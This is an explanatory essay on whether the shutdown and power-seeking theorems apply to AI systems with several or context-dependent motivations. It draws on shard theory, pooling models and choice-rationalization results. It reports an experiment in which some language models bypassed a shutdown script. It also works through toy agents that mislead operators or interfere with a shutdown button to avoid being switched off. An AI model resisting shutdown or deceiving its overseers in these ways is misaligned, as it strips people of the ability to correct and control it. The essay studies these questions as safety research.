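# Do shutdown and power-seeking theorems apply to AI systems with several or context-dependent motivations?

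## What do shutdown and power-seeking theorems claim, and about what kind of agent?

Shutdown theorems and power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about artificial agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve some end. A shutdown theorem gives conditions under which an agent will interfere with its off button. A power-seeking theorem gives conditions under which most of the goals an agent might have would lead it to stay switched on and keep its options open. AI safety researchers cite both as reasons to expect that capable systems will be hard to correct.

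Most of these theorems describe an agent with one stable set of preferences. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that learn their behaviour in training, and nobody writes preferences into them. Some researchers prefer to describe such a network as a bundle of values that different situations activate, or as several parties that compete with or block one another. Whether a theorem still applies under either description depends on its assumptions.

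### Policies, training and reward

A policy is a mapping from what a system observes to what it does. A thermostat has a very small policy that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. A neural network can have a far larger policy because it computes its output using a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights automatically. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the network acts in an environment, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm changes the weights so that actions that led to high scores become more likely in similar situations.

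Reward in this sense is a signal that changes the network. The network need not adopt reward as a goal, or the goal its designers had in mind. Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot in its offices and gives reward whenever a floor sensor reports no dust. Training might produce a policy that removes dust wherever there is any, a policy that keeps the sensor reading low by whatever means, or a policy that vacuums grey carpet and ignores wooden floors. If the offices have only grey carpet and the sensor is out of reach, all three policies get the same reward, and they behave differently only when the robot moves to another building. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, make the same point in technical terms. Reward supplies gradients, the directions in which the algorithm adjusts the weights, and so affects how the network generalizes,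 but it does not ensure that the trained agent will optimize reward in situations unlike its training.

Many power-seeking theorems are about reward functions. A result about agents that maximize a reward function applies to a trained network only with a further premise connecting the network to such an agent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes this premise explicit, stating that the theory predicts power-seeking insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function that trained them. Turner and Tadepalli suggest a looser connection, which they label as speculation. A very capable trained agent may pursue goals that the network represents internally, and different reward functions would probably produce different internal goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. Thornley's *The shutdown problem*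 (2024) uses no such premise. Its model contains no reward function and describes an agent whose training is already over.

### The vocabulary of preference

A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, ending when the agent shuts down. An agent rarely knows which trajectory an action will lead to, so it chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella, thinking there is a 30% chance of rain, has chosen a lottery with a 30% chance of a wet walk, even if it is not going to rain.

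Thornley starts with weak preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. Every other preference relation between X and Y is defined by whether the agent weakly prefers X to Y and whether it weakly prefers Y to X.

| Weakly prefers X to Y? | Weakly prefers Y to X? | Relation | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for X | Tea rather than coffee at breakfast |
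| No | Yes | Strict preference for Y | Coffee rather than tea |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference | Two identical cartons of milk on a shelf |
| No | No | Preferential gap | A job near family in Lisbon, a more interesting job in Oslo |

Indifference and a preferential gap can look the same from outside, since the agent favours neither option in either case. A small improvement to one option distinguishes them. If someone tapes a coin to one of the milk cartons, the shopper will take that one. If the Lisbon salary rises by fifty euros a year, a person who was torn between the jobs may well stay torn. Preferences that contain at least one such gap are incomplete. The only rule linking preference to behaviour in Thornley's model is that an agent reliably avoids any action it ranks strictly below another available action.

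A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. For example, an agent might assign 10 to a dry walk without an umbrella, 0 to a wet walk without one, and 6 to a walk with an umbrella in any weather. At a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is more than 6, so the agent leaves it. At a 50% chance, the expected utility of leaving it falls to 5, so the agent takes it. A utility maximizer is an agent whose choices maximize expected utility for one fixed utility function. Such an agent has no preferential gaps, because for any two options, either one has a higher expected utility or the two are equal.

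One utility function can represent many concerns. If someone looking for a flat cares about rent, daylight and her commute, and trades them off at the same rate in every flat, a single function describes her preferences. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies a similar idea to the common argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. An agent's goals may include some, such as respect for human preferences, that count against staying switched on. We can therefore conclude little from the fact that self-preservation serves one goal until we know what all the agent's goals are and how much weight each has. So an agent with several goals can still fit the single-agent picture. The difficulty starts when the weights change from one situation to the next, or when there is no rate of exchange between the goals.

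### The shutdown problem

MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is easy to switch off. As Thornley observes, it does not know that people could shut it down and could do nothing to stop them, so its goals, if it has any, make no difference. That changes once an agent understands that people can switch it off and has the means to interfere, for instance by disabling the switch, copying itself to another server or talking its operators out of it. The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an agent that, even with such abilities, would

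1. shut down when someone presses the shutdown button,
2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

Without the demand for competence, the problem would be trivial, because a machine that does nothing is safe to switch off. The agent is also barred from causing the button to be pressed because, as Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain in *Corrigibility*, an agent that finds shutdown attractive enough might deliberately do harm to frighten its programmers into pressing it. Thorstad drops this ban because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down. He also replaces the button with a more general request to shut down, and lets the desirable behaviour depend on the circumstances.

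Corrigibility, the broader property that Soares and colleagues introduced, requires more than Thornley's three tests. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so that any agent it creates is corrigible too. Soares and colleagues studied the shutdown button because shutdown is a crude form of correction that is simple enough to formalize, and they did not intend the button as an engineering proposal. A system could therefore pass Thornley's tests and still not be corrigible, for instance if it noticed that its shutdown button was failing and did not report it.

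### What the theorems conclude

Soares and colleagues consider a utility maximizer with one utility function for when nobody presses its shutdown button and another, which favours shutting down, for when somebody does. They prove that the agent will give up something it values to make a press less likely if the utility of shutting down is too low, or more likely if that utility is too high.

Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. Under conditions he calls "innocuous-seeming", an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause one. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up earlier to control the button later.

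The first power-seeking theorems appeared in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The paper proves that in many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Turner and Tadepalli then show that the agent need not be optimal. A similar tendency appears in any retargetable decision procedure, which is roughly one where swapping the parameters changes which outcomes it chooses.

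A version of the video game Pac-Man shows the kind of counting involved. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him; if he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, cherry and apple. A fruit has the highest value in four of them, so a Pac-Man who maximizes value stays alive in those four.

The shutdown theorems describe what follows from a particular agent's preferences. The power-seeking theorems describe what holds for most possible reward functions or parameter settings, but a company's training methods might favour unusual ones. Turner and colleagues studied optimal policies and left learned ones to future work. In one later attempt to cover learned policies, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume, as Thorstad reconstructs their argument, that training is equally likely to instil any reward function that fits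 the training data. Thorstad finds this implausible. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal one kind of pet is unlikely to steal another kind just because that animal never came up in training.

### One set of preferences or several

To ascribe preferences to a system is to describe it as having them, based on its behaviour or on what researchers find inside it. A defender of the theorems does not need to find a utility function written in the weights. Thornley says that readers who object to talk of machines knowing and wanting can say "acts like" instead, so that MuZero acts like it knows that rooks are worth more than knights and acts like it wants checkmate. Someone who has never looked inside the program can use that description to predict that it will not normally give up a rook for a knight. The defender can add that a system must be quite consistent to be useful, since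 few people would buy one that pursues a goal one minute and undoes its own work the next.

However, ascribing a utility function to a system based on its behaviour can be trivial. Any policy maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly the actions the policy takes and 0 to all others. Such a function fits all past behaviour but doesn't help predict future behaviour. The ascription is useful only when the function is simple enough to predict choices that nobody has yet observed. A single fixed function may predict these choices poorly, because a trained network's behaviour can change sharply with context.

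Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when told to. He interprets this as an unconditional preference for eating the thing and a different preference conditional on the command. The dog's behavior also fits an explanation with two motivations, appetite and obedience, in which the command activates the second.

Language models present the same puzzle. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, thirteen models were working through maths problems when they learned that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models released in 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) bypassed the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt also told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. One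 could ascribe to GPT-5 a drive to finish tasks and a separate disposition to comply, with the extra instruction determining which prevails. One could equally ascribe to it a single preference for doing what the user wants, and say that the instruction made the user's wishes clearer. A follow-up at Google DeepMind gives some support to the second reading, because three leading models stopped resisting once the researchers told them how to shut themselves down. But it doesn't rule out the first, since a clearer instruction might also trigger compliance more strongly.

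A component, as used here, is any part-motivation that someone ascribes to a system. Some components are contextual values, which are learned influences on decisions that are active in some situations and absent in others, as when a person is tidy at work and messy at home. Shard theory, a hypothesis about how training shapes values, explains trained networks in terms of contextual values. Other components are subagents, which have their own preferences over outcomes, like two housemates who share a car and disagree about where to drive it.

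### Three possible answers

The theorems may still apply to a system with several motivations, because a system can have many components and still meet every condition of a theorem in the choices it makes as a whole. For example, if housemates who share a car agree on a fixed formula for weighing their wishes, they will choose the same routes as a single person whose preferences combined theirs in that way. A theorem about the driver's choices would then apply even though the housemates still disagree.

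The theorems may also fail to apply because the system violates a condition that the proof needs. It might reverse its ranking of two options from one setting to another, or have a preferential gap where the theorem requires a definite ranking. Thornley points out that to be sure an agent won't manipulate the shutdown button, we must be sure that it violates at least one condition of his theorems. But an agent that violates a condition may still resist shutdown for reasons the theorems don't cover.

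The remaining possibility is that the theorems apply only under dominance, when one component determines the system's choice in a given situation. For example, a person with many interests who smells smoke at night is concerned only with safety for the next few minutes. If a threat of shutdown affects a network similarly, a theorem that usually misdescribes the network could describe it accurately when someone tries to shut it down.

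## What does it mean to say that a trained network has several motivations?

An AI agent is halfway through writing a company's quarterly report when its operator tells it to stop. Its past behaviour suggests that it wants both to finish the report and to obey its operator. Saying that such a system has several motivations can mean at least four different things, and each leads to a different prediction about how the agent will respond.

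Suppose the agent has four options, and a finishing component and an obedience component each score every option from 0 to 10. The numbers are illustrative.

| Option | Finishing score | Obedience score |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on to the end | 10 | 0 |
| Ask for another hour | 8 | 4 |
| Ask for ten more minutes | 6 | 7 |
| Stop at once | 0 | 10 |

### Four ways to combine two motivations

In a weighted sum, the agent multiplies each score by a fixed weight, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total:

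U(x) = w₁ × finishing(x) + w₂ × obedience(x)

With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the four totals are 4, 5.6, 6.6 and 6, so the agent asks for ten minutes. Like the person looking for a flat, this agent is still one utility maximizer, because it always trades finishing against obedience at the same rate. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) takes this rule from welfare economics, where it is the standard way to combine several people's utilities, and applies it to the parts of a neural network.

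With contextual values, the weights depend on the situation, and in the extreme case one component has all the weight. Suppose that only the obedience component is active when the operator's message arrives in a chat window, and only the finishing component is active when the same message appears in a log file. The agent then stops in the first case and carries on in the second, even though its options lead to the same results in both. No fixed pair of weights produces both choices, because stopping has the highest total only if obedience weighs at least twice as much as finishing, and carrying on does only if finishing weighs at least twice as much as obedience.

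A committee with vetoes leaves its default option only for an alternative that no member scores below the default. If the default is to continue whatever the agent is already doing, an agent that was writing when the message arrived keeps writing, because every alternative has a lower finishing score. An agent that was idle stays idle, because every alternative has a lower obedience score. Small improvements don't change this. If the operator offers to save the draft, raising the finishing score of stopping from 0 to 2, the finishing component still vetoes stopping. An agent that behaves like this appears to have a preferential gap, which is why some researchers use committees to model incomplete preferences.

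Components that bargain settle on an option that leaves each of them better off than it would be without an agreement. A standard rule, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, selects the option with the largest product of gains over this fallback. Suppose that without an agreement the agent freezes, and both components score 0. The products for the four options are then 0, 32, 42 and 0, and the agent asks for ten minutes, which is also the choice under the weighted sum. Now suppose that without an agreement the agent instead produces a partial report and a late apology, worth 5 to the finishing component and 2 to the obedience component. Asking for ten minutes now has a product of 1 × 5 = 5, and asking for an hour has a product of 3 × 2 = 6. The agent therefore asks for an hour, although the scores of the four options have not changed.

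### Shard theory

Shard theory is the best-known attempt to explain how a network might come to have contextual values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in 2022 as a theory of human values, which they call shards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives friendship as an example. Seeing a friend smile activates the brain's reward circuitry. The brain then assigns credit for the reward by strengthening the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. These thoughts also generalize to influence later decisions, which creates a friendship shard.

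Reinforcement learning similarly strengthens the computations in a network that came before a reward. Suppose training rewarded the office agent in some episodes for completing documents and in others for stopping when a user told it to in a chat window. It might acquire a finishing shard that half-written documents activate and an obedience shard that chat messages activate, neither of which has to motivate it to seek reward.

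According to the AI researcher LawrenceC's critical summary *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), most shards respond to concepts in the agent's model of the world. A baby's juice shard, for example, is about juice more than the taste of sugar or the reward that follows. On this account, active shards "bid" for plans by influencing a planner in whatever ways have led to favourable plans in the past, rather than voting on actions directly. If remembering juice has tended to end with the baby drinking juice, reinforcement will shape the juice shard to bring up that memory at the right moments. There is no reason to expect the shard to draw the planner's attention to a juice pouch if that has never happened before. In the office agent, the finishing shard might draw attention to a missing table and the obedience shard to an unanswered message.

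By default, shards don't plan. They carry out strategies learned through reinforcement, and the planner searches for plans. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, Pope says that human values influence both which plans come to mind and how people rank them. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks first of the fire brigade, and it doesn't occur to them that an explosion would also get her out. If obedience worked this way in the office agent, the agent might never consider ignoring the operator. An observer who studied only how the agent ranks plans would then miss much of obedience's influence.

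LawrenceC contrasts shard theory with subagent models, in which every part maximizes its own utility function. Shards need not be rational, and some are little more than reflexes. But shard theory requires every value to come from past reinforcement, which subagent models do not. The line between shards and subagents is not sharp. One commenter on the post pointed out that subagents too can be inactive most of the time, and that some may simply be habits. LawrenceC found the phrase "habitual subagents" odd because "agent" implies some pursuit of goals. The overview *Shard Theory* brings shards closer to subagents, suggesting that shards in large networks could be intelligent enough to play "negotiation games with each other". Such bargaining raises the question of whether the shards would eventually merge.

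### The complaint that shard theory is too vague

LawrenceC mainly objects that shard theory doesn't precisely define a shard or give a procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. The theory also doesn't specify what form the shards' bids take, how the planner works, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. LawrenceC sympathizes with the theory's intuitions and wants more detailed models of agents' internals, but is unsure how to identify shards in a neural network "or even myself".

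How bids combine matters because the same components can produce different behavior under different rules. In a footnote, LawrenceC sketches a toy model in which each shard outputs a single number. The softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities, and the agent follows one shard, drawn at random with those probabilities. If the finishing shard outputs 2 and the obedience shard outputs 0, the agent follows the finishing shard about 88% of the time. Alternatively, every active shard could contribute to each action's score, and the network could apply softmax to the totals.

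These two rules correspond to two ways of combining probability distributions that Lee and colleagues compare. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of what the components would do, which is equivalent to picking one component at random and letting it decide. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the components' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

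P(x) = P₁(x)^β₁ × P₂(x)^β₂ / Z

Here β₁ and β₂ are weights that sum to one, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they also sum to one. Suppose that the finishing component would carry on with probability 60%, ask for more time with probability 30% and stop with probability 10%, and that the obedience component would do so with probabilities 10%, 30% and 60%. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 35%, 30% and 35%, so asking for more time is the least likely action. Logarithmic pooling gives 31%, 38% and 31%, so asking for more time is the most likely action.

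Lee and colleagues also study when every component scores better in the combination than alone, where a component's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the outcome. Under linear pooling, if any component gains, another loses. The same is true of logarithmic pooling when two differing components are combined and there are only two possible outcomes. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit every component. So an agent that can only carry on or stop cannot serve one component better without serving the other worse, but an agent that can also ask for time may be able to serve both better. Suppose the finishing component gives asking 90%, carrying on 7% and stopping 3%, while the obedience component gives them 90%, 3% and 7%. Equal-weight logarithmic pooling raises the probability of asking to 90.8%, and each component's score improves slightly, from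 −0.386 to −0.381.

A network whose output scores are a sum of contributions from its parts fits logarithmic pooling exactly, and many modern networks have a final layer that allows their scores to be broken down this way. But we should be careful about inferring motivations from this fit. Lee and colleagues treat the logarithm of a probability as a utility because training pushes networks to increase it, but a network could assign an output a high probability without preferring it, just as a forecaster can expect rain without wanting it. The pooling model also describes a single moment and leaves out how the components' probabilities depend on the preceding text, so a network could be a weighted sum at every moment and still have different weights from one message to the next.

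Defenders of shard theory reply to the complaint about predictions by pointing to things the theory rules out. Reinforcement builds a shard in particular situations, so the shard should be most active in similar ones. In psychology experiments, people have followed cruel orders from a man in a lab coat, which resembles situations where deferring to authority was rewarded. It would count against the theory if small dogs made people just as deferential. Similarly, the office agent should obey most reliably when a message looks like the stop messages from its training. This is a prediction, but it depends on how similarity is measured, and someone who chooses the measure after seeing the behaviour can explain almost anything.

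Some of the disagreement is about whether contextual values would survive broad training. LawrenceC argues that as systems learn from more kinds of tasks, fewer features remain perfectly correlated with reward, so training should favour agents that pursue some representation of reward itself over agents that pursue imperfect stand-ins for it. For instance, an office agent that had received stop messages through every possible channel would be unlikely to end up with a value tied to chat windows. One reply in the discussion of the post is that training only acts on what the agent actually does. If a glitch in a game gave a million points for a precise sequence of 300 actions, an agent that never stumbled on that sequence would never learn to seek it. Both points are plausible, and how much a network's values vary with context may depend on how varied its training was.

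### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Before looking for evidence for a description of a network's motivations, we need to know whether any behaviour could count against it. No behaviour could count against the claim that a network maximises some utility function over whole histories.

Any policy that picks a definite action after every possible history of observations and actions maximizes expected utility for some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to a trajectory if every action in it is the one the policy picks, and 0 to every other trajectory. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, which is the highest possible utility. If a policy sometimes chooses at random, the function can instead assign 1 to the trajectories in which every action is one the policy might have taken.

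It matters that the function scores the whole trajectory. Suppose it instead gave the agent a point for each action that matches the policy, and the policy is to shut down at any step where a new stop message arrives and keep working at every other step. If a stop message arrives at the third step, an agent that obeys collects three points. An agent that ignores it misses the third point, but if no other stop message arrives, it can match the policy by working for ten more steps, for a total of twelve points. The function that was supposed to describe an obedient agent would then give disobedience the higher score. Scoring whole trajectories avoids this, because one wrong action reduces the total to zero.

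The argument works equally well for a creature that only twitches, an example discussed in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The essay argues that there is still some pressure towards pursuing goals, and the construction is compatible with that. It shows that being describable as a utility maximizer is no evidence of having goals, but a network might have goals for other reasons, such as training that rewards it for bringing about particular results.

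Limiting what the utility function can depend on gives the description some content. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows this for an agent that acts over several steps. If we can choose the rewards at earlier steps freely, any policy is optimal for some rewards, because we can always make the immediate reward for the policy's next action large enough to outweigh everything later. In the theorem, those earlier rewards are zero and only the final state has value. Suppose that the office agent could still reach either a finished report or a cancelled one on both Monday and Tuesday, and that it heads for the finished report on Monday and the cancelled one on Tuesday. If only the final state matters, the agent must be indifferent between the two. We can always explain such behaviour by indifference, so the restriction is informative only if we have reason to think the agent isn't indifferent.

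### Any behaviour fits enough orderings

Describing an agent as having several motivations can be just as empty. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002) considers a decision maker who picks exactly one option from every possible menu. A single ordering of the options explains all of these choices only if removing unchosen options from a menu never changes the choice. Otherwise, we can try to explain the choices with several orderings, so that each choice is the best option on its menu according to at least one of them. This is a simple form of contextual values, in which each menu activates one ordering.

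With N options, N orderings are always enough, because each can have a different option at the top. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 are enough. They take an option b that the decision maker does not choose from the full menu and, for each other option a, build an ordering with a first and b second. If the decision maker chooses a, the ordering with a first explains the choice. If the decision maker chooses b, the menu must lack some other option x, because b is not the choice from the full menu. The ordering with x first and b second then explains the choice, because b is the highest-ranked option available.

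Three orderings can therefore explain any pattern of choices among the office agent's four options, so ascribing three orderings to the agent without saying when each applies claims nothing. A single ordering explains only 24 of the 20,736 ways to make one choice from every menu, so ascribing one is a bold claim that most patterns of choice would refute. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as N grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 orderings can explain shrinks towards zero. An explanation that needs only two or three orderings for a large set of options is therefore informative, and they conclude that an explanation means less the more orderings it uses.

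Models in which components combine their scores instead of taking turns are more constrained than a list of orderings, but we can still make them fit by adding components. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* examines models in which an agent aggregates several utility functions in a way that can depend on the menu. Under one extra assumption, called scale-invariance, at most five utility functions are generically enough for each "mistake", meaning each departure from consistent choice. So an agent with ten mistakes might need up to fifty utility functions.

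It is also easy to misjudge from a verbal description how many orderings an agent needs. Kalai and colleagues give two similar-sounding procedures that we can apply to the office agent:

- The agent picks the most obedient option available, unless that option's obedience score is below 5, in which case it picks whatever is best for the report. A single ordering explains this agent: stop, ask for ten minutes, carry on, ask for an hour.
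- The agent picks the most obedient option available, unless that option's finishing score is below 5, in which case it picks whatever is best for the report. When all four options are available, stopping is the most obedient but has a finishing score of 0, so the agent carries on. If we remove the option to stop, it asks for ten minutes. No single ordering explains both choices.

Both procedures refer to two motives, but only the agent with a minimum finishing score lacks a single stable ranking. Offering that agent the chance to stop immediately also makes it less cooperative, which is surprising in a system that people want to be able to stop.

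### Three tests for choosing a description

The first test is whether a description fits the same behaviour with fewer parameters. Suppose we have logged a thousand of the office agent's choices. A weighted sum with one adjustable weight predicts 900 of them correctly. If we use one weight for chat messages and another for everything else, we predict 990. This is good evidence for contextual values, because we explain ninety more choices by adding only one number and a short rule for when to use it. If we had needed a separate exception for each of those ninety choices, we would only have restated the log. The parameter count therefore has to include the rule for when each component is active. Kalai and colleagues concede that counting orderings alone is crude for this reason and call for more "structured" explanations.

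The number of motivations we count also depends on how we describe the agent. A diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows a simple rule. But if we assume that a single preference ordering determines each choice, Kalai and colleagues show that explaining the diner's choices from a list of N wines requires log₂N orderings, or ten for a thousand wines. Explaining a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale requires more than 9,400 orderings when there are 10,000 possible candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the voter may be better described as balancing two opposed considerations in every choice. An agent could therefore seem to have many separate motivations if we assume that only one determines each choice, but have a simple description if we allow several to be balanced at once.

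A network's weights describe its behavior far more compactly than a table listing its response to every possible history, which would not fit in the physical universe. It is an empirical question whether motivations can provide a description much shorter than the weights.

The second test is whether a description predicts choices in situations other than those used to construct it. We can run several experiments of this kind with the office agent's four options. In the first row of the table below, a chat message arrives while the agent is writing, and the fallback is 0 for both components. Each later row changes one thing.

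| Situation | Weighted sum | Contextual values | Committee | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ask for ten minutes | Stop | Carry on | Ask for ten minutes |
| Message appears in a log file | Ask for ten minutes | Carry on | Carry on | Ask for ten minutes |
| Agent is idle when the message arrives | Ask for ten minutes | Stop | Stay stopped | Ask for ten minutes |
| Operator saves the draft, so the finishing score of stopping rises to 2 | Stop | Stop | Carry on | Ask for ten minutes |
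| Fallback rises to 5 for finishing and 2 for obedience | Ask for ten minutes | Stop | Carry on | Ask for an hour |

These comparisons need care, because a change of situation can also change what the agent believes. Kalai and colleagues discuss a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but orders steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. The diner could have two preference orderings, with the frog's legs determining which one applies, or one stable preference, with the frog's legs taken as a sign that the kitchen is good. Likewise, an agent that obeys a chat message and ignores a log entry may doubt that the log entry came from its operator. Before concluding that its values changed, we should repeat the experiment with the sender's identity equally clear in both places.

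Even if we could predict a network's behaviour perfectly, we couldn't tell from behaviour alone whether it has one obedience component or two identical ones with half the weight each. The two arrangements give the same result in a weighted sum or a logarithmic pool.

The third test is whether a description predicts the effect of intervening on the network's internals. Suppose researchers suppress a pattern of activity that seems to carry the obedience component. If the network is a weighted sum, the agent should move towards finishing in every situation where obedience had affected its choice, including when the message appears in a log file. If the network has contextual values, the agent's behaviour should change when the message is in the chat window but not when it is in the log, where obedience was already inactive. If the network is a committee, it loses a veto, so an idle agent should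 start writing and an agent that was already writing should carry on.

LawrenceC proposed looking for shards inside small networks trained by reinforcement learning, and researchers have since intervened on one such network, which solves mazes. The results of an intervention can be misleading, because suppressing a pattern of activity may damage abilities unrelated to obedience. If the office agent ignores stop messages after the intervention, researchers should check that it can still read them. They should also suppress other patterns of similar strength and see whether that has the same effect.

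## Do the shutdown theorems apply to an agent whose values change with context?

A change of values doesn't by itself put an agent outside the shutdown theorems. The oldest of these theorems, by Soares and colleagues, is about an agent that cares about its work until somebody presses its shutdown button, and afterwards only about shutting down. Similarly, the office agent cares about obedience only after a chat message. The agent with the shutdown button is still a utility maximizer, because a single utility function over whole histories can score histories with a button press by one rule and histories without one by another.

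### An agent with a switch

The 2015 model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Suppose that working to the end is worth 10 to the office agent, that shutting down after a press is worth c, and that the operator has an even chance of pressing the button. The agent could send a misleading progress update, which costs it 1 and cuts the chance of a press to 10%. It could also alarm the operator, which costs it 1 and raises the chance to 90%. The expected utilities are:

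- do neither: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c
- mislead the operator: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c
- alarm the operator: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c

The agent does better by misleading the operator than by leaving the operator alone if c is below 7.75, and better by alarming the operator if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist for any manipulative actions of this form. Between the thresholds the agent leaves the operator alone, but this range shrinks as the utility lost by manipulating falls. If manipulating loses no utility, only c = 10 is safe.

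The safe value of c also changes with the agent's assignment. If the agent receives a more important assignment and working to the end becomes worth 20, a previously safe value of c now gives it a reason to mislead the operator. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery.

### The First Theorem

Thornley does without the utility function and asks what an agent will do if its preferences merely satisfy certain conditions. His setting is a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three actions:

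- Leave: leave the button alone, in which case the agent expects a press with probability g.
- Prevent: try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f.
- Cause: try to cause a press, which raises the probability to h.

If the button is pressed, the agent shuts down immediately. Otherwise, it keeps running. The action changes only the chance of a press. It uses no time or energy and doesn't affect what would happen in either case. For the office agent, let f, g and h be 10%, 50% and 90%.

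The First Theorem has six conditions. The right-hand column shows how the office agent might violate each of them.

| Condition | What it requires | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | If the agent weakly prefers X to Y given one set of options, it does so given every set | It prefers stopping to carrying on until someone also offers it ten more minutes |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses this to work out which lottery each present action gives | It blocks the button without considering what it would do afterwards |
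| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in its actions in shutdown-influencing states | It dislikes having touched the button, even if nothing else is different |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | The agent doesn't care how a lottery divides probability between parts that it is indifferent between | It is indifferent between two file formats but dislikes not knowing which it will get |
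| Transitivity | If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z | It ranks three options in a circle |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X (and otherwise Y) to a lower one | It prefers running to shutdown but doesn't care whether the chance of shutdown is 4% or 2% |

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects to happen after one, and Cause if it has the opposite preference.

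The proof for an agent that prefers to keep running starts with Backward Induction, which implies that the agent treats Prevent as a 10% chance of shutdown and a 90% chance of running, Leave as an even chance of each, and Cause as a 90% chance of shutdown. The two indifference conditions imply that running is equally good whichever action came before it, and that shutdown is too, so the three actions differ to the agent only in their chances. Better Chances implies that it prefers a 10% chance of shutdown to a 50% or 90% chance, and Transitivity combines these comparisons into a ranking with Prevent at the top. An agent in Thornley's model never takes an action that it ranks strictly below another, so it takes Prevent.

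### Discrimination and patience

The First Theorem has no implications for an agent that has no preference between running and shutdown. The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. It assumes only Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. Under Completeness, an agent that lacks a preference between X and Y is indifferent between them. Transitivity then implies that any option it ranks above X also ranks above Y, and any option it ranks below X also ranks below Y.

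Suppose the office agent is indifferent between shutting down at noon with five pages written and shutting down at six o'clock with eight pages written. If it prefers six pages to five when both trajectories end at noon, it must prefer six pages at noon to eight pages at six o'clock. A useful agent has many such preferences among trajectories of the same length, so it will have many preferences between shorter and longer ones. It will therefore have a reason to choose Prevent or Cause in many shutdown-influencing states.

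Interfering with a shutdown button takes time and effort in practice, and the Third Theorem takes this into account. Thornley assumes that a number, called utility, can represent how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. He also adds a condition called Pareto Indifference, which requires the agent to be indifferent between trajectories if they have the same utility at every step and the button is pressed at the same time in each. The theorem also assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity, and it applies wherever the agent is patient, meaning willing to accept less utility now in exchange for enough more later.

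The office agent writes ten pages in the morning, and would write ten more in the afternoon if nobody shut it down at noon. It is patient enough to prefer eight pages followed by fifteen to ten followed by ten, and to prefer ten followed by ten to twelve followed by five. By Completeness, at least one of two things must be true:

- It ranks ten pages followed by ten at least as high as ten followed by shutdown. Then it prefers eight followed by fifteen to ten followed by shutdown, so it would give up two morning pages to avoid the shutdown.
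- It ranks ten pages followed by shutdown at least as high as ten followed by ten. Then it prefers ten followed by shutdown to twelve followed by five, so it would give up two morning pages to bring the shutdown about.

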